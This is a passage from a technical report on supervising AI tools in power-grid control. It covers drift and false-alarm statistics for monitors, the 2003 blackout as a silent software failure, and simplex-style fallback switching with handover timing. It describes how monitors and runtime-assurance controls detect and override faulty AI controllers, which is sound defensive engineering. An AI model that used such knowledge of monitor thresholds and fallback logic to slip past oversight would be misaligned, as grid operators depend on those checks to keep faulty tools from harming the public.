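Comparing each forecast with what happened can reveal any fault that makes the forecast worse, even one nobody anticipated. However, the evidence arrives late, because an error in a day-ahead forecast cannot be measured until the next day. If an operator declines a recommendation, there is no outcome to compare it with.

An alarm on single large errors is easy to set up but slow when an error grows gradually. A running sum is faster. Cooper and colleagues describe a common version, CUSUM, which updates a number S with every new observation Z:

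Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + L(Zₙ))

L is positive when the observation fits a changed process better than the normal one, and negative otherwise. Small errors in both directions keep S near zero, while a persistent error in one direction increases it.

On the invented evening, the forecast was 100 megawatts too low at 17:00, 700 at 18:00 and 1,500 at 19:00. Suppose its errors normally have a spread of 300 megawatts, and measurements come every five minutes. An alarm set at three times the normal spread, or 900 megawatts, would sound at about 18:15. A CUSUM designed to find a lasting shift of 300 megawatts adds (error − 150)/300 to its sum S at each measurement. If its alarm is set at S = 5, it would sound at 17:45. The extra half hour would give the system operator enough time to start the gas turbines, but 17:45 would still be far too late to start the steam plants.

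This calculation assumes that successive errors are independent. Real forecast errors persist, because a cloud bank that makes one five-minute value wrong usually affects the next one too. The same settings would therefore produce more false alarms than the theory predicts. Cooper and colleagues raise the same concern about measurement data, and recommend giving researchers access to more real records to find out how practical these methods are.

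Forecast ranges allow a similar comparison. If a tool gives a 90% range for every hour, about two or three of a day's 24 outcomes should fall outside it. Seven or more misses would occur on fewer than 1% of days if the ranges were right and the misses independent. In Yao and colleagues' study of a computing cluster, one model's ranges held only 63.4% of the outcomes, which would average almost nine misses a day.

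### Why most alarms can be false

As with the screening tool described earlier, false alarms from any of these checks can outnumber true ones when real dangers are rare. Dziho shows the size of this effect with figures from a teaching example, in which a classifier (a program that sorts cases into groups) predicts which nodes of a 180-node distribution network are likely to have voltage problems. Texas Reliability Entity has not deployed the tool and does not develop AI models.

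The test set contained 21 nodes at risk and 24 normal ones. The classifier found 16 of the risks, missed 5, and raised 2 false alarms, so 89% of its 18 alarms were true. But almost half of the test cases were real risks, a far larger share than a working grid would have. If only 1% of cases are real risks, and the classifier detects risks and raises false alarms at the same rates, 10,000 cases give the following result.

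| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risks | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Normal cases | 825 | 9,075 | 9,900 |

Only 76 of 901 alarms are true, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of real risks, d the share of them the tool detects and f the share of normal cases it wrongly flags, the share of true alarms is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

However, two false alarms among 24 cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate f precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. At 1%, 43% of the alarms would be true, but at 27% only 3% would be. Accuracy doesn't help in judging such a tool, because a useless program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the 10,000 cases, while the classifier was 84% accurate in the test.

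Better detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. If Zhang's test caught 95% of unfamiliar conditions and wrongly flagged 5.8% of familiar ones, about one in seven of its alarms would be correct on a grid where 1% of conditions were unfamiliar.

An alarm is more likely to be true if a second check also raises one. If that check had the same error rates as the classifier and its errors were independent, both would flag 58 of the 100 real risks and about 69 normal cases, so nearly half of the double alarms would be true. But requiring both alarms would mean missing 42 of the risks instead of 24. That may be acceptable for a message that interrupts a system operator, with single alarms going to an engineer who reviews them later.

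### When to withdraw a tool

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance for the tool. It gives no numbers, and no single threshold can apply generally, because the tolerable error depends on how much the grid can absorb.

For a forecast, the reserve limits how large an error can be allowed to grow before an alarm. In the invented evening, the reserve could cover the loss of the largest plant only until the forecast was 800 megawatts too low, at about 18:08. An alarm set at 900 megawatts would have come too late, even though that threshold looks statistically sensible. The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the remedy, and the gas turbines needed 20 minutes.

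For a tool that acts on the grid, engineers can set the threshold using cases in which the tool caused harm. Zhang collected simulated conditions, kept apart from the training data, in which the learned controller performed markedly worse than a reference controller. Zhang then computed the disagreement score for each condition and chose a threshold that 90% of the scores exceeded. When the score was above the threshold, a conventional optimisation took over.

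Zhang found that this removed 94.0% of the excess cost of broken limits in critical conditions, but the conventional controller was used in 75.8% of the test episodes. Loosening the threshold to let 20% of the harmful calibration cases through lowered these figures to 88.0% and 61.5%. The conventional controller would take over less often on a grid where unusual conditions were rarer than in these tests. Even so, a company that insists on catching nearly every harmful case may have its AI tool out of service much of the time. The company also has to set the threshold again whenever it retrains the tool, because scores from separately trained models are not on the same scale.

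A warning can also be made to depend on the problem persisting. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of robots, set its threshold at the level that 5% of scores from normal operation exceed, and gave a warning only after two crossings in a row. A grid tool that produced a score every five minutes would cross such a threshold about 14 times on a normal day, but would do so twice in a row less than once a day if the scores were independent. Waiting for the second crossing delays the warning by one interval. It also doesn't fix a score that is poor at telling failure from normal operation. Without any intervention, the robot study's scores ranked a failing moment above a normal one only 59–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

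There is much less evidence on how quickly malfunctions are detected than on how often. Zhang scored whole simulated days, so the 95% detection rate doesn't show whether the alarm would come in the first hour of a malfunction or the last. If the tool is actively controlling the grid, a late alarm may mean that the system switches to a fallback only after the damage is done.

### What people can check without the tool

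A system operator has several sources of information that bypass the AI tool, and some also bypass the control centre's computers. CISA recommends training staff to use alternative sensors, such as voltage readings, to check an AI system's output.

Frequency is the easiest quantity to check, because a meter plugged into any socket on the same grid can measure it. If it is falling while the tool reports a surplus, something is wrong. A perfectly steady reading is also suspicious, since real frequency always varies. But frequency is an insensitive test on a large interconnected grid. If a shortage of 20,000 megawatts lowers the frequency by one hertz, an error of 500 megawatts changes it by only 0.025 hertz, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

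The same 500 megawatts shows up much more clearly on the tie-lines, the lines that connect an area to its neighbours. If the area is short of power, most of the missing power flows in over these lines, and the system operator can compare the total with the agreed exchange. A tie-line also has a control room at each end, often with separate meters and software. If operators in the two rooms compare readings for the same line by telephone and the values differ, they know that one of the measurements is wrong, even if every program in both rooms is running normally.

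These checks reveal errors in a tool's estimate of the grid's present state. They are little help in judging a forecast for six hours ahead, and no one can work out by hand whether the grid would stay secure after each of thousands of possible outages.

Staff at power plants and substations provide the remaining check, often without being asked. A plant operator may call because a new set-point makes no sense, or a substation crew may report that a breaker is open when the control-room screen shows it as closed. A single caller may be mistaken, but if two callers in different places contradict the screen, the system operator has good reason to check the tool's inputs before acting on its next recommendation.

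## The 2003 blackout: a tool failure that operators did not notice

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the system operators did not suspect the failure for almost an hour and a half. In that time, trees short-circuited three of their main transmission lines. The blackout that followed hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

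The tools that failed were conventional software without machine learning, but the case is an unusually well documented silent failure because investigators could compare computer records with recorded telephone calls. Most of what follows comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The alarm software belonged to FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, including Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 such areas. American Electric Power (AEP), whose reliability coordinator was PJM, ran the grid to the south. A few 345-kilovolt lines carried much of the power into Cleveland and Akron, alongside a weaker 138-kilovolt network.

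### MISO loses its state estimator

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator gave a result with too large an error, because its model still showed a line in service after it had gone out. To find the problem, an engineer switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. The engineer corrected the model, had a good result by 13:00, and went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

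A colleague noticed at about 14:40 that the program wasn't running. By then a tree had knocked out another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, and the model didn't include that change either. At 15:08 the engineer identified the line, removed it from the model and got a valid result. But the operators in MISO's control room checked their outage schedule and said the line was in service. The engineer put the line back in the model, and the program failed again.

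At about 15:30, a call to PJM confirmed that the line had been out since 14:02. MISO's contingency analysis produced a result at 15:41, and both programs were running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. For most of the afternoon, MISO, which should have warned FirstEnergy, could not calculate the effect of the next line failure.

### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to two processes that wrote to the same data structure at the same moment, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find it and had to slow the program down to reproduce it. GE's customers had run the software for more than three million hours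 without encountering the bug.

The energy management system (EMS) did not report that its alarm program had failed. The rest of the EMS still collected correct measurements and could send commands. A system operator could have found a tripped line by checking the displays one at a time, but had no reason to, because an empty alarm list normally meant that nothing had happened. FirstEnergy also had no map board, the wall diagram many control rooms use to show their main lines and plants.

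Meanwhile, unprocessed alarms piled up. At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed too, at 14:54. Automatic generation control (AGC) stopped when the backup failed, though this seems to have done no harm. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Several paper charts, including the one for area control error (ACE), showed straight lines. Someone mentioned "flatlining" in a recorded conversation at 15:01, but the investigators found no sign that anyone reported the charts.

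Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer support staff. They didn't notify the system operators when they started work or when they restarted the main server at 15:08. The restart diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. Alarms were still not reaching the operators, but nobody asked them whether they were.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, published in July 2004, points out that nothing monitored the alarm program, so the support staff could not see the fault for its first 40 minutes either. Even at 14:54 they knew only that a server's functions had stopped working. If they had told the operators that much, the operators would have had 11 minutes' notice before losing the first of the three lines.

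### The lines and the telephone calls

AEP gave FirstEnergy's operators the first information that contradicted what they saw in their control room. At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared, touched a tree, tripped and switched itself back on. AEP called five minutes later to ask about it, but the operators had seen nothing. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51 but did not pursue it, because their control room had no trace of the event.

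AEP called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator repeated that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. An AEP technician at the substation had confirmed the trip, but a minute later AEP decided to treat some of its own records of it as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's mistaken belief had made AEP less confident in its own data, which were correct.

By this time FirstEnergy had lost its first line for good. All three lines below hit trees, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating.

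| 345-kilovolt line | Out for good at | Load, % of emergency rating | When FirstEnergy knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44 | After a call at 15:36, according to the company; investigators found no record of it before the blackout |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88 | By 15:56 |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93 | 15:45, in a call from AEP |

MISO received a signal that breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened. But its software didn't link the breakers to the line, and its operators didn't learn that the line was out until that evening.

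Within minutes of the Hanna–Juniper trip, FirstEnergy received calls from several places. The operator of the Mansfield power plant reported voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's own control centre in Reading, Pennsylvania, reported that fault recorders had gone off, and the Perry nuclear plant reported that its meters were jumping. The callers were reading different instruments but agreed that something was wrong. The system operators began to believe them but thought the trouble was elsewhere. One thought it had to be in the local distribution network or "somebody else's problem", explaining, "I'm not showing anything."

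MISO called at 15:36 to warn that losing the Hanna–Juniper line would overload another line. At the start of the call, MISO didn't know that Hanna–Juniper had already been out for four minutes.

At 15:41 the lights flickered in FirstEnergy's control building as it switched to emergency power. A minute later, one of the operators told the support staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" and that "we've got something seriously sick". This is the first firm evidence that anyone in the control room suspected the software, and it came 88 minutes after the last alarm. NERC notes that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have appeared in that time.

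The operators did not immediately understand what was happening. A tree-trimming crew that had watched the Hanna–Juniper fault reported it at 15:45 but named the wrong line, one on which the operator could see power flowing. When PJM called at 15:56 to say that the Sammis–Star line was beyond its emergency limit, FirstEnergy couldn't confirm it. FirstEnergy's limit for that line was 1,310 megavolt-amperes and PJM's was 1,076, so a flow between the two would be an overload only by PJM's limit. FirstEnergy's side still thought that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

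Trust in the screens explains only part of this. FirstEnergy's operators also rarely told one another about the calls they took, so each call could seem unrelated to the others. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no set briefing when shifts changed. One log records the loss of alarms at 14:14 and another at 15:45, but the investigators couldn't tell whether someone had added the 14:14 entry afterwards.

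Once the support staff knew about the alarms, they discussed a full restart of the EMS with the operators but decided against it. The grid was already in a precarious state, a restart would have left the operators with even fewer functions while it ran, and nobody knew how long it would take. It would probably have worked, since a full restart fixed the fault early the next morning.

### The cascade

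After three 345-kilovolt lines went out of service, the power they had carried moved to the 138-kilovolt network. Starting at 15:39, sixteen of the smaller lines failed, many because they overheated and sagged into something below. These failures cut off about 600 megawatts of demand in and around Akron.

At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line disconnected, although it hadn't touched anything. Its protective relay measured a very high current and a low voltage, a combination that also occurs in a distant short circuit, and opened the line. This cut the 345-kilovolt route from eastern Ohio into northern Ohio. The power it had carried overloaded lines in neighbouring areas, where relays responded in the same way. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. No one could have stopped this phase, so any action to prevent the blackout had to come before Sammis–Star tripped.

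### How much demand, and by when

The most promising action was to disconnect customers around Cleveland and Akron. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated disconnecting them at two different times that afternoon.

Before 15:41, cutting 500 megawatts of demand, about 7% of the area's total, would have lowered the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating. It would also have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7% to 95.6% of nominal, just above the 95% that the investigators considered the safe minimum. Cutting another 500 megawatts would have lowered the line's load to 81%. Neither cut was certain to keep the line in service, because it had already touched a tree. But the simulation indicated that shedding this demand would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line.

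After the Star–South Canton line went out of service, the necessary cut grew to 1,500 megawatts, or 22% of local demand. That cut would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% to 101% of its rating. The 1,500 megawatts is about 2.4% of the demand in the area that the blackout eventually hit.

The deadline is less clear than the amount. The task force concludes that cutting 1,500 megawatts at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but it also warns that by 15:46 even a large cut may have been too late. The smaller lines were failing one after another by then, and each failure raised the amount needed. On a cautious reading, the operators had until about 15:45 to make a cut that was likely to work.

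With working alarms, the operators would have known about the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line at 15:05 and had roughly 40 minutes to act. Instead, they began to understand the situation at about 15:45, when they had almost no time left. They would also have struggled to act that fast, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers by remote command and its plan for reducing demand relied on sending people out to do the switching. It had no automatic scheme to disconnect customers when the voltage fell.

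Other remedies were weaker. AEP and PJM had started to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades across the region, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The investigators found that the cut would have done little to relieve Star–South Canton, which was mainly carrying power for local customers. NERC suggests that operators who knew Harding–Chamberlin was out could have considered switching it back on in an emergency. The task force thought this unlikely to succeed because the tree was still there.

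Working alarms also might not have led anyone to disconnect customers. After Harding–Chamberlin tripped, every remaining line was still within its normal rating. The danger was in what the next failure would do, which only contingency analysis could show. FirstEnergy had a program for this, but it had been troublesome since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had a question, and nobody consulted it that afternoon. The missing alarm would have given them a reason to run the analysis, but they would still have had to run it, believe the result and act on it.

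### The software fault among the other causes

At 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid was secure by the N-1 rule. The investigators tested more than 800 possible single failures, and none would have broken a limit. The hot weather, the heavy power transfers and the earlier plant failures are therefore not enough to explain the blackout.

The computer fault led to a blackout because there were overgrown trees under the power lines. NERC considers it extremely unlikely that all three lines would have tripped within about half an hour if the ground under them had been clear. FirstEnergy cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry, and a crew was working only three spans away when the Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree.

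NERC calls something a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. Its list names only failures by people and organisations, so the crashed alarm program is not on it. FirstEnergy had no system to detect that the alarms were down, no procedure for telling the operators and no other quick view of the whole grid. It also did not run a full test after the restart or analyse contingencies regularly. The other causes are poor tree clearance and the lack of effective help from the reliability coordinators.

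The two investigations disagree about the role of planning. The task force puts FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid first among four groups of causes. The company's study for that summer assumed that one large power plant would be out of service, but on the day of the blackout four generating units were out, including Eastlake 5, which had tripped at 13:31. The investigators also found no plan for losing the Perry nuclear plant, the largest in the area. NERC agrees that the Cleveland area was close to a voltage collapse, but doesn't count this as a cause because the blackout began differently. Under either view, weak planning left the operators without a prepared response.

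FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, and they had never been through a major disturbance or practised one on a simulator. They had the authority to disconnect customers, but the company never declared an emergency. The alarm program had failed before, and one employee told the investigators that such failures were not unusual. People at FirstEnergy therefore knew that the alarms could stop, but they had no routine for checking whether they had stopped.

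### What carries over to AI tools

The 2003 blackout provides no direct evidence about AI, but an AI tool that filters alarms or lists dangerous outages could fail unnoticed in the same way. It also reports only problems, so an empty screen can mean either that the grid is safe or that the tool has failed. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics missed the frozen alarms, but a harmless test alarm sent through the whole system every few minutes would have exposed the fault.

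An AI tool could fail differently from FirstEnergy's alarm program. That program failed to pass on information, but the correct measurements were still there for anyone who looked, and callers could describe what their own meters showed. Such readings help much less when the tool's fault is a bad forecast for the evening. A faulty tool that controls equipment might also send it wrong commands, which FirstEnergy's software did not do.

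The Ohio operators also had recent practice, because they chose their own actions every day. Early that afternoon, one of them had phoned a series of power plants to ask for help with the voltage. But they didn't know that there was now anything to do. The case therefore can't show how well people would take over a task that an AI tool had been doing for months. It also can't show how often a silent failure ends in a blackout, because the investigators examined this one only after the blackout had happened.

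## Fallback layers and automatic switching

In Ohio in 2003, the backup server didn't help because it took over the same stalled alarm program. A second copy of an AI control tool would have the same weakness, since both copies would contain any fault in the model. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, cites the nuclear industry's experience that identical digital controls share software faults. That industry's established defence is a backup with a different design. Grid operators already have such backups, because conventional controls keep running beneath the AI tools.

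### The layers and what each one needs

When an AI tool fails, its task usually falls back to conventional software first, then to fixed schedules and local automatic settings, and finally to people. Some failures can skip layers. For example, if a communications fault stops both the AI tool and automatic generation control (AGC), control passes straight to the local settings at the power plants.

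| Layer | What it needs | What the grid loses on stepping down to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI control tool | Fresh data like its training data, its servers and any vendor link, someone to supervise it | |
| Conventional optimisation or AGC | SCADA data, control-centre computers, links to power plants; optimisation also needs an accurate grid model | Foresight or speed, and usually some money |
| Fixed schedules and local settings | A schedule sent out beforehand, meters at the plant | Coordination between plants, control of line flows |
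| People | Trained staff, telephone or radio, some view of the grid | Speed, and the number of things they can adjust at once |

If Swiss grid balancing switched from AI to conventional control, it would mainly lose the ability to anticipate imbalances, because a controller like AGC reacts only to those that already exist. The grid would therefore use more of the expensive automatic reserve.

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grids for testing learned controllers, gives a rough measure of how much of their benefit a local setting preserves. In one task, the controllers managed small power sources on a local network. Hardly any method broke the voltage limits in ordinary conditions. When the researchers narrowed the permitted voltage band, the network was outside it for 8.73 steps per run with no control, 5.97 with a simple local rule and 4.91 with the best learned controllers. The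 local rule therefore kept 72% of the improvement in voltage, but only about 27% of the saving in power losses. One learned controller did worse than the local rule, with 7.94 steps outside the band, even though its training explicitly penalized violations.

Line flows are harder to protect locally than frequency, because a plant can measure frequency at its own terminals but not the loading of a line 300 kilometres away. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) examines what would happen if the western North American grid lost all data and voice links. Under a written rule for this case, plant staff there leave the governor alone when the frequency is near 60 hertz. Outside that band they change output by about 1% of capacity per minute, and further out they change it as fast as they can. This holds the frequency, but how much each plant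 contributes depends on how quickly its staff react.

To see how that affects the lines, the researchers simulated 1,000 random ways of sharing the same total output, with each plant up to 15% above or below its planned level. In some of them, the flow between Oregon and California far exceeded the lines' capacity. About 13% of cases had no power-flow solution, probably because of voltage problems that substation staff could correct. Guttromson and colleagues stress that a complete loss of communications is extremely unlikely, and losing one AI tool would leave most links working. They recommend that grid operators continually prepare and send out emergency schedules while communications still work, so that plants don't have to rely on frequency alone.

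If all of this fails, relays in substations disconnect customers. In the United States, they can cut up to 25% of demand, in steps as the grid's frequency falls from 59.1 to 58.3 hertz. They need only a local frequency measurement, but they can't keep a hospital connected while disconnecting less critical customers on the same feeder.

An AI tool that only gives advice may not need a fallback switch. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, updated in February 2026, expects AI fault detection to remain a passive aid for the first few years, while conventional protection runs independently. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a US government name for AI.) If such a tool fails, nobody has to change a protection setting. But people must review its findings, which takes away much of its speed advantage.

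### The simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) is the classic account of automatic fallback. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and safely updating control software while it was running.

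The architecture combines an advanced controller, a simple controller and a monitor that switches between them. The advanced controller performs better but has no safety guarantee, while engineers have verified that the simple one keeps the system safe. Runtime assurance is the broader term for methods that supervise an unverified controller in this way while it operates.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, a slow but proven program sorts it again. This works because the list can be checked before anyone uses it. A command to a power plant, however, starts to change the grid as soon as it arrives, and it may be impossible to tell in advance whether it is right. A simplex monitor therefore tracks the state of the physical system and checks whether the simple controller could still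 keep it safe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does. A grid fallback could ignore cost, for instance, if it kept voltages and flows within limits. The paper also distinguishes between switching and shielding. A shield leaves the advanced controller in charge but rejects or changes its unsafe actions. Malik's one-step check, described earlier, is a shield, while Zhang's system switches to a conventional optimisation program.

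Safety filters and simplex systems both have drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), a study of mobile robots, notes that safety filters can make the control signal chatter, or jump rapidly back and forth. A simplex system has to switch to its simple controller earlier than necessary if engineers can prove that controller safe only in a small region.

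*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the design suits AI because a company can retrain the model without repeating the safety argument, provided that argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback. But it warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the conditions for this. Zhang's monitor also lacks this advantage because it needs a new threshold after each retraining, whereas a monitor that checks measured line loading would not need one.

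The monitor may itself be a learned model. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), a trained classifier approves or blocks the actions of learned controllers. The mathematical guarantee only bounds the probability that an approved action will violate a voltage limit, and that bound depends on how often the classifier is wrong about actions in operation. In conditions unlike its training data, the classifier could fail at the same time as the controllers.

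### Safe and recoverable states

The safe set, S, contains every state in which the grid is within its limits. The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the fallback can return the grid to normal without the grid leaving S. R is usually smaller than S because the fallback takes time to act and has limited power.

For example, suppose batteries are covering a shortage of 300 megawatts, and the fallback is to start gas turbines, which takes 20 minutes. The batteries need 100 megawatt-hours to last that long. If they hold only 60, they will be empty after 12 minutes. The grid is still within its limits, so its state is safe, but that state is no longer recoverable by this fallback.

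*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, calls confusing the two sets a common error. A monitor that waits until the edge of the safe set switches too late. It has to switch while the state is still recoverable, and it must allow for the delay before the fallback has control. Let τ be that delay, x the present state, and Reach(x, τ) every state the grid could get into within τ, whatever the AI tool does. The tool may stay in charge only while

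Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

As soon as any of those states lies outside R, the monitor has to switch.

The same work requires the fallback to have more authority than the controller it replaces, so that it can undo what that controller did. If a faulty AI tool can shift 200 megawatts of battery output in a minute and the fallback can adjust plants by only 50 megawatts per minute, one minute of wrong commands takes four minutes to reverse.

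Calculating R for a whole grid is difficult, but researchers have done it for small systems. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) derives the switching condition automatically from a proof that the simple controller is safe. The researchers applied this method to a neural network controlling a microgrid, a small local grid, and it kept the microgrid safe even when they attacked the neural network.

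### How early the handover must begin

For a single line, the condition comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI tool that should be relieving a line fails, and the line's loading rises by 1% of its limit per minute. Detection takes 2 minutes, the fallback needs 5 to take over, and its corrective action takes another 3 to work. The loading rises by 10 percentage points in those 10 minutes, so the handover, counted from the start of detection, must begin by 90%. In general, if the loading rises by r percentage points per minute, the latest starting point is

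100 − r × (detection + takeover + corrective action)

If a line's loading is rising by 1% of its limit per minute, a corrective action that takes 3 minutes must start by 97% to prevent an overload. Detection and takeover take another 7 minutes, so the handover must begin by 90%. If the loading rises by 2% per minute, the handover must begin by 80%.

| Line loading when | 1% per minute, start at 90% | 2% per minute, start at 80% | 2% per minute, start at 90% |
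|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| The monitor detects it | 92% | 84% | 94% |
| The fallback takes control | 97% | 94% | 104% |
| The corrective action is complete | 100% | 100% | 110% |

If the company keeps the old threshold, the line reaches its limit after 5 minutes, 2 minutes before the takeover is complete (last column).

If automatic switching lets the fallback take control in 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes, the handover can begin as late as 94.8% with the slower ramp and 89.7% with the faster one. Better detection would save at most another 2 minutes.

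The calculation should use the fastest ramp that is likely to occur, and engineers have to subtract the measurement error from the result. If the actual loading could be 2 percentage points higher than the reading, the first threshold becomes 88%. A threshold calculated this way doesn't help when another line trips and its load arrives all at once. To satisfy the N-1 rule, the calculation therefore has to start from the loading the line would have after the worst single outage.

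### Changing controllers without a jolt

Suppose an AI tool has set a power plant to 420 megawatts, and the fallback calculates that the plant should produce 300. A sudden order to drop 120 megawatts would disturb the grid, and the plant probably couldn't follow it. The fallback should start from the current set point and move gradually to the one it calculated, which takes 12 minutes at 10 megawatts per minute.

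Controllers like AGC need an additional step because they add up past errors. A common form calculates the set point u as

u = K · e + I

where e is the present error, K a fixed factor and I the running total of past errors. If the total keeps growing while another controller is in charge, the set point will jump when AGC takes over. To avoid this, the software sets I to u − K · e at the moment of switching, using the set point u already in force. With a set point of 420, an error of 20 and a factor of 0.5, I becomes 410, and the first new order is exactly 420.

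A gradual change uses part of the time budget. If the old set point is dangerous, perhaps because the tool got the sign of an imbalance wrong, the fallback has to move as fast as the plant allows, even if this causes some disturbance.

The simplest fallback is to hold the last value the AI tool sent. This is usually harmless for a few minutes but becomes dangerous as conditions change. A battery that started charging at 100 megawatts at midday might still be charging when evening demand peaks. A battery discharging at 100 megawatts with 200 megawatt-hours left will stop after two hours. The last value may also be wrong already, because a monitor that takes 2 minutes to detect a fault lets through 2 minutes of bad commands. The software should therefore return to the last value from before the fault, hold it for a limited time and then move to a default.

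With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth between the tool and the fallback. If the fallback takes over above 90% loading and the tool returns below it, a line that hovers between 89% and 91% could cause a switch every minute. Engineers can prevent this by letting the tool return only after the loading has stayed below, say, 80% for 15 minutes. The delay should apply only to the return, because waiting an extra minute before switching to the fallback would use up a percentage point of the budget.

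In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), also about robots, the advanced controller can resume control once the system is safe and stable. On a grid, stability is weak evidence that the tool has recovered, because it may only show that the fallback is working. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) modelled handovers between people and AI agents, with coding agents as their example. They penalised every handover, which discourages repeated switching. They assumed that supervisors see errors promptly, but noted that late detection could let errors accumulate before the takeover and make longer periods of supervision worthwhile.

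The system operator also needs a switch that forces the fallback, since people may notice faults that the monitor misses. The switch should block the tool's commands where the energy management system receives them, because a request to stop won't work if the tool has frozen. It should also start the same gradual transfer that the monitor triggers, and keep the tool off until a person turns it back on. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes steady operation, in which a supervisor can interrupt the AI and take back control, from tasks such as balancing within milliseconds, for which people are too slow. In those tasks, a manual switch can only keep the tool off after an automatic fallback has acted.

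Some designs give the operator a dial as well. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, studied inverters, the electronics that connect batteries and solar plants to the grid. When an inverter has lost part of its capacity, the operator chooses a number μ that determines how much of the rest to hold back. Above a soft limit L, the controller replaces its intended output u₀ with

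(u₀ + μ · L) / (1 + μ)

If the inverter can produce 100 megawatts, the soft limit is 80 and the intended output is 110, setting μ to 2 produces an output of 90 megawatts. That leaves 10 megawatts for the next disturbance, but the voltage follows its target less closely. The evidence comes from a simulated inverter with an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself using fixed equations, without machine learning.

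### Batteries and solar plants that lose contact

Many batteries and solar plants can store default settings and return to them if no new command arrives within a set time. The best default depends on what the AI tool was using the plant for. Suppose the tool had cut a 100-megawatt solar plant to 60 megawatts to protect a line. If the plant goes back to full output when it loses contact, it may overload that line. Staying at 60 megawatts wastes energy on many days but keeps the line safe.

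Batteries eventually run empty or full, so they can't hold a set point indefinitely. A reasonable default for a battery that loses contact is to move slowly to zero and then respond only to the local frequency, discharging when it is low and charging when it is high. The change should be slow because many batteries may lose contact together. If 40 batteries are each supplying 25 megawatts and all stop at once, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power plant produces. If they reduce their output steadily to zero over 20 minutes, other plants need to make up only 50 megawatts per minute.

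An ordinary local frequency response slows a fall in frequency but doesn't guarantee that it will stay above a particular limit. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, added a safety filter to each inverter that corrects its power using only local measurements. If h is the distance between the frequency and its lower limit, the filter aims to ensure that

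dh/dt ≥ −a · h

where a is a fixed positive number. The closer the frequency is to the limit, the more slowly it may fall. With a at 2 per second, it may fall by up to 0.4 hertz per second when it is 0.2 hertz above the limit, but by only 0.1 when it is 0.05 above. As long as the condition holds, the frequency can't cross the limit.

The researchers tested the filters in a detailed simulation of a modified 39-node grid. When two inverters reached their maximum power after a sudden rise in demand, the frequency at one of them fell below the limit, though it had stayed above the limit in the simulation without a cap on power. Slow filters also led to violations, which appeared once the filter time constant exceeded about 0.012 seconds and grew as it increased. A solar plant already producing all it can has no spare power for such a filter to use, so this kind of default works only if the plant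 or a battery keeps some capacity in reserve.

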